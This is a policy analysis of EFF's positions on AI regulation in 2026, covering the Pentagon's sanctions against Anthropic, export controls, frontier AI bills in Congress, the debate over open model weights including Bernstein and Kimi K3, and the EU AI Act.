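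On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

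Anthropic sued, and EFF supported it with a brief arguing that building a language model involves many expressive choices, so forcing a company to remove its guardrails would compel speech. The court provisionally blocked the sanctions in March. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) followed in June, filed jointly with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the First Amendment Lawyers Association, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress, which had fought both of Wiener's bills.

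On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing beforehand and violated the statute on supply chain risks. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still buy from someone else but could not try to ruin a supplier for criticising it.

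*Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the decision but pointed out that the court had not decided whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on a licensing law that treats all developers alike. EFF also thought the ruling did not fix the underlying problem, which was that Congress had not adequately limited AI surveillance, so Americans' privacy depended on contract talks between the military and a private company.

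### Export controls and the unpublished framework

In early June, while the lawsuit was still pending, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for testing. Just Security, a legal journal, reports that an abandoned draft allowed up to 90 days for review before release. The signed order allowed 30 days and explicitly stated that it created no mandate.

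Days later the administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic complied by shutting both down for everyone. EFF attributed the controls to an executive order, but according to Adam Conner's analysis in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, they came from the Commerce Department, and the models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile OpenAI had yielded to less formal pressure. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, but said this should not become the long-term default.

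The administration finished its testing framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In October Conner still could not determine which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

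Noble and McSherry had objected in June that the government put export controls only on Anthropic, with which it was already in a public fight, while asking its competitors only for voluntary testing. They argued that rival models had similar hacking abilities. Whether or not Mythos was unusually dangerous, a safety rule should apply to every model that poses the same danger. When officials apply it to only one company, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a precaution or a punishment, and other companies learn what happens to those who refuse the Pentagon. The restrictions on GPT-5.6, which came a week after their post, weaken the claim that the administration was singling out Anthropic but support the broader complaint, since OpenAI was now giving way to pressure that had no basis in a published rule.

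Safety advocates mostly concluded from the same events that the government needed clearer powers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the controls as the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact, but agreed with Anthropic that the government should still be able to block unsafe releases. On the forum LessWrong, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had already called the order a de facto mandatory licensing requirement. On this view, officials impose licensing even when there is no licensing law, and they do so without criteria, deadlines or a duty to give reasons. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

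The Anthropic case gives some support to each side. Hegseth ignored the definitions and procedures in an existing statute on supply chain risks, which is a reason to doubt that careful drafting will restrain a determined official. But the judge could strike down the designation partly because there was a written law to measure it against, whereas OpenAI had nothing comparable to challenge when it held back GPT-5.6. This evidence suggests that clear statutes are better than unwritten pressure. It is less clear that Congress should give the executive a new power to withhold approval, given how the executive used the powers it already had.

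### State laws and the bills in Congress

EFF and many safety groups agree that Congress and the president should not override state AI laws. EFF wrote in February 2026 that complete preemption would thwart efforts to protect people from the real harms of AI. Two months earlier, Trump had issued an order against state AI regulation. *Trump's Executive Order Hands AI's Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025), from Economic Security California Action, condemned the order. That group co-sponsored both S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53. EFF mainly wants to preserve state protections against biased decisions and surveillance, but safety groups also want to keep the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

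A narrower form of preemption is more divisive. As of July 2026, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, Trahan's summary of the bill listed all three states' laws among those it would override. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

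*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compared three major frontier AI proposals in Congress. None had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

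EFF's published principles apply to these bills even where it has not judged them by name. The MONITOR Act is a plain case of developer licensing, which EFF's 2023 framework opposed. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is much closer to the limit on unreasonable risks that Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues asked for. All three bills would give the power to block a model to the department that imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June.

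## Open model weights and the EU AI Act

The weights of a large model are billions or trillions of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American AI companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so customers can use the models without having a copy. A licensing rule matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because afterwards neither the developer nor the government controls the model.

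### The case for publishing weights

In March 2024, EFF and 22 other organisations signed *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, a letter to the US Commerce Secretary. Two of the signatories, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, publish open models themselves.

The letter argues that open models are easier to check. An auditor who has the weights can study the model's inner workings and retrain it to see what it might do, rather than only sending it questions. Open weights let researchers and journalists test for discrimination without the company's permission. Open models also help competition, because a small firm can adapt an existing model without paying to train one.

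Open models also help protect privacy, because a human rights group with sensitive records can run one on its own computers and never send the records to an AI company. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* extends this point to activists living under authoritarian governments, arguing that open models are indispensable to them.

The signatories conceded that openness sometimes makes risks worse. They asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and older tools. To assess a claim that open models help spread disinformation, for example, a regulator should ask how much harder the job would be with a closed image generator or Photoshop. The Center for Democracy & Technology, another signatory, went further in its own filing, warning that broad regulation of open models based on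 speculative risks could undermine democratic values (CDT, 2024).

In its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, EFF recommended that the government favour tools developed on free and open-source principles, because openness lets outsiders evaluate whether the tools work and keeps public money from benefiting only the biggest companies. Open weights only partly meet this standard. They let outsiders run and test a model, but they don't reveal its training data or how the developer trained it. A police department could buy an open-weight system and still be unable to explain where the system's errors came from.

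### *Bernstein* and code as speech

EFF's argument that the First Amendment protects published models goes back to one of its first major cases. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle and its source code. The US government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed an export licence to put the code online. EFF sued on his behalf in 1995. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, and wrote that she saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French.

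The Ninth Circuit agreed with the result by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority rejected the idea that a practical function removes protection for speech, and noted that the Supreme Court had not considered whether the fire provided warmth when it heard the case of a man who burned his draft card.

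The court then found three faults in the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited their discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the President. An applicant who was refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court.

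EFF says the case established that code is speech, but the Ninth Circuit said it was not holding that all software is expressive. It expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought even source code was more like conduct than speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Junger v. Daley* is a better precedent for EFF, because another appeals court held there in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, though it said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

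Weights are a harder case because they resemble object code more than the text Bernstein wanted to publish. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages and was incomplete, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody wrote those numbers one by one or can read them as an explanation of an idea, but a computer can run them with a little ordinary software.

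A court might still protect model weights for two reasons. First, researchers exchange and study weights to test scientific claims, and a table of measurements can be part of a scientific publication even if few people read every entry. Second, EFF argued in the Anthropic case that building a language model involves many expressive choices, which would protect the model as the product of those choices even if its weights are unreadable. The judge left that question open.

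*Bernstein* is more useful for its reasoning about official discretion. The encryption rules, which the Commerce Department ran by then, closely resemble the department's export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. The court worried that a licensing power with no real limits intimidates people even if officials never abuse it, and cited software vendors who had kept their complaints quiet because they were at the regulators' mercy. OpenAI was in much the same position when it held back GPT-5.6. But to use this reasoning, a developer must first persuade a court that releasing a model is closely enough connected to expression.

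### What a licensing law would have to survive

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher work at organisations concerned with severe AI risk, and they want the government to be able to block dangerous releases. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), they ask which laws allowing this would survive in court. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights. They overstate their legal support by reading *Bernstein* as refusing to protect object code, a question the court declined to decide. Their comparison between weights and object code is still reasonable.

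They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection anyway. Requiring a licence to release models would then be an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts can accept such a restraint if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government has to justify a refusal. These safeguards would correct the faults in the encryption rules. The law might not need all of them if a court found that it regulated only how people release models, regardless of the models' content.

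Safety tests could complicate this, because many check what a model writes. Mark and Scher accept that instructions for a biological weapon are speech. A rule against models that produce them could therefore face strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrow and serve a compelling interest. Their best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect courts to accept a similar argument about biological weapons, but think that loss of control may be too abstract for some judges. Those judges would be distinguishing between documented and speculative harms, much as EFF does.

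Administrative law is a bigger obstacle. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authority from Congress before they decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think AI licensing is plainly such a question and that no agency has that authority. They think the Defense Production Act doesn't provide it either, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, not to restrict them. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to effectively withdraw two models without any new statute, which complicates this conclusion.

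Even with a new law, an agency would take a long time to make rules. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, one to six months in public comment, and another 90 days in a final review. Approval to collect information from companies can add 208 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process. EFF is unlikely to agree. In 2025, it told the government to use public notice and comment before adopting AI for important decisions. Outsiders would need the same chance to object to a licensing standard that was vague or that a large company had helped to write.

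### The case for limits

EFF's preferred remedies mostly apply after someone has misused a model, when the law punishes the user or makes the developer fix the problem. The case for limiting open weights is strongest as an objection to this approach. A company that runs a closed model can repair it, suspend a dangerous user or shut the model down, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can release a better version but cannot delete the old copies.

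Safeguards can also be removed with minimal effort, and thousands of variants without them already circulate, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The paper argues that policies designed for open-source software therefore do not carry over to AI models. Installing a patch fixes a PHP flaw on a server, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a patch that restores them.

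The marginal-risk test has a weakness here too, because once one developer has published a dangerous model, the next similar release adds little risk. A regulator that judged each release only by the risk it added could approve many small increases without ever deciding whether the total risk was acceptable. The test is still useful for claims such as the one about disinformation, where the older tools are just as good.

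Supporters of limits also have to account for foreign developers. An American licensing law could keep American companies, but not Chinese ones, from publishing weights. American researchers might then lose their domestic open models while criminals downloaded foreign ones.

### From the NTIA report to Kimi K3

The 2024 letter went to the department that oversees the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was then studying the question for the Biden administration. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. At the time, companies such as Meta and Google published some of their models, though not always the most advanced.

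The argument resumed two years later, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, cites independent measures that put the model within one generation of the leading American models, and it was far cheaper than comparable models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the leading Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

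On 24 July, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that compared open models to the open-source software behind most of the internet. Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google joined days later, after their absence drew attention. Nvidia had a commercial reason to defend open models because it sells the chips they run on.

Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests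 for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also preferred testing to a ban, and suggested that models could be required to pass tests before entering the American market.

In the title of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) adds that the company just wants to ban everything that makes them good. That is unfair to the testing proposal, which would exempt less capable models and apply to Anthropic too. But Masnick has a point about the effect, because if regulators require safeguards that users cannot remove, a closed model may pass where an equally capable open one fails. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and wants tests to settle the matter. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, so the proposal depends on China's cooperation.

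The two sides disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face reportedly used an open model to defend against the July breach, which is a real example of the benefit. A defender that runs its own model doesn't have to wait for an AI company to approve its work. Amodei gives biology as an example of the opposite. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Repairing software is easier than developing a defence against a virus, so the Hugging Face example is little evidence about biological risk.

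EFF's principles suggest how it would judge these proposals. A ban on Chinese models is hard to reconcile with use-based regulation because it would restrict a whole technology based on its origin. Compulsory tests would amount to developer licensing if the government could block a model that failed. EFF might accept a narrower duty to test carefully, since in September 2026 it called for a law against unreasonable risks to public security.

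### How the EU AI Act compares

The European Union tried to regulate both AI models and their uses in one law, the AI Act of 2024. EFF has written much less about it than about American bills, so most of the comparison here is inferred from EFF's general positions.

The Act has banned some uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025. It classes others as high-risk, including many systems for hiring, credit, policing and migration, and requires documentation, risk management and human oversight for them. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

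This part of the Act is close to the use-based regulation that EFF wants, but the exceptions are wide. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), from EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, warns that the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by police could legitimise the practice. EDRi also published a statement on migration, which objects that police, migration and security bodies escape the most important safeguards and that companies may still export systems banned in Europe. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* adds that some exemptions last until at least 2031.

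These criticisms are the groups' own, but they are consistent with EFF's stated positions. EFF lists government facial recognition among the documented harms of AI and wants government systems to be open to audit. For high-risk uses, the Act relies partly on human oversight, but EFF would go further and keep AI entirely out of decisions to arrest or deport someone.

The rules for general-purpose models fit EFF's approach less well, because they apply before anyone has used the model for a particular purpose. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in S.B. 1047. The developer of such a model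 must notify the Commission, test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

EFF has a stated objection to that threshold. In the letter it signed in 2024, it asked for measures of risk that do not rely only on computing power. However, the Act requires notice instead of a licence, and its security and incident duties resemble what EFF began to accept after the breaches of 2026. EFF would probably welcome the exemption of open-source models from most of the documentation rules. These models are still subject to the copyright and training-data duties, and they lose the exemption if they pose a systemic risk.

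The Act also requires developers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. EFF was still critical of such rules in 2025, when it described watermarking requirements as "riddled with practical points of failure". Open weights add another point of failure, because a person who runs the model on their own computer can often switch off the code that adds the mark.
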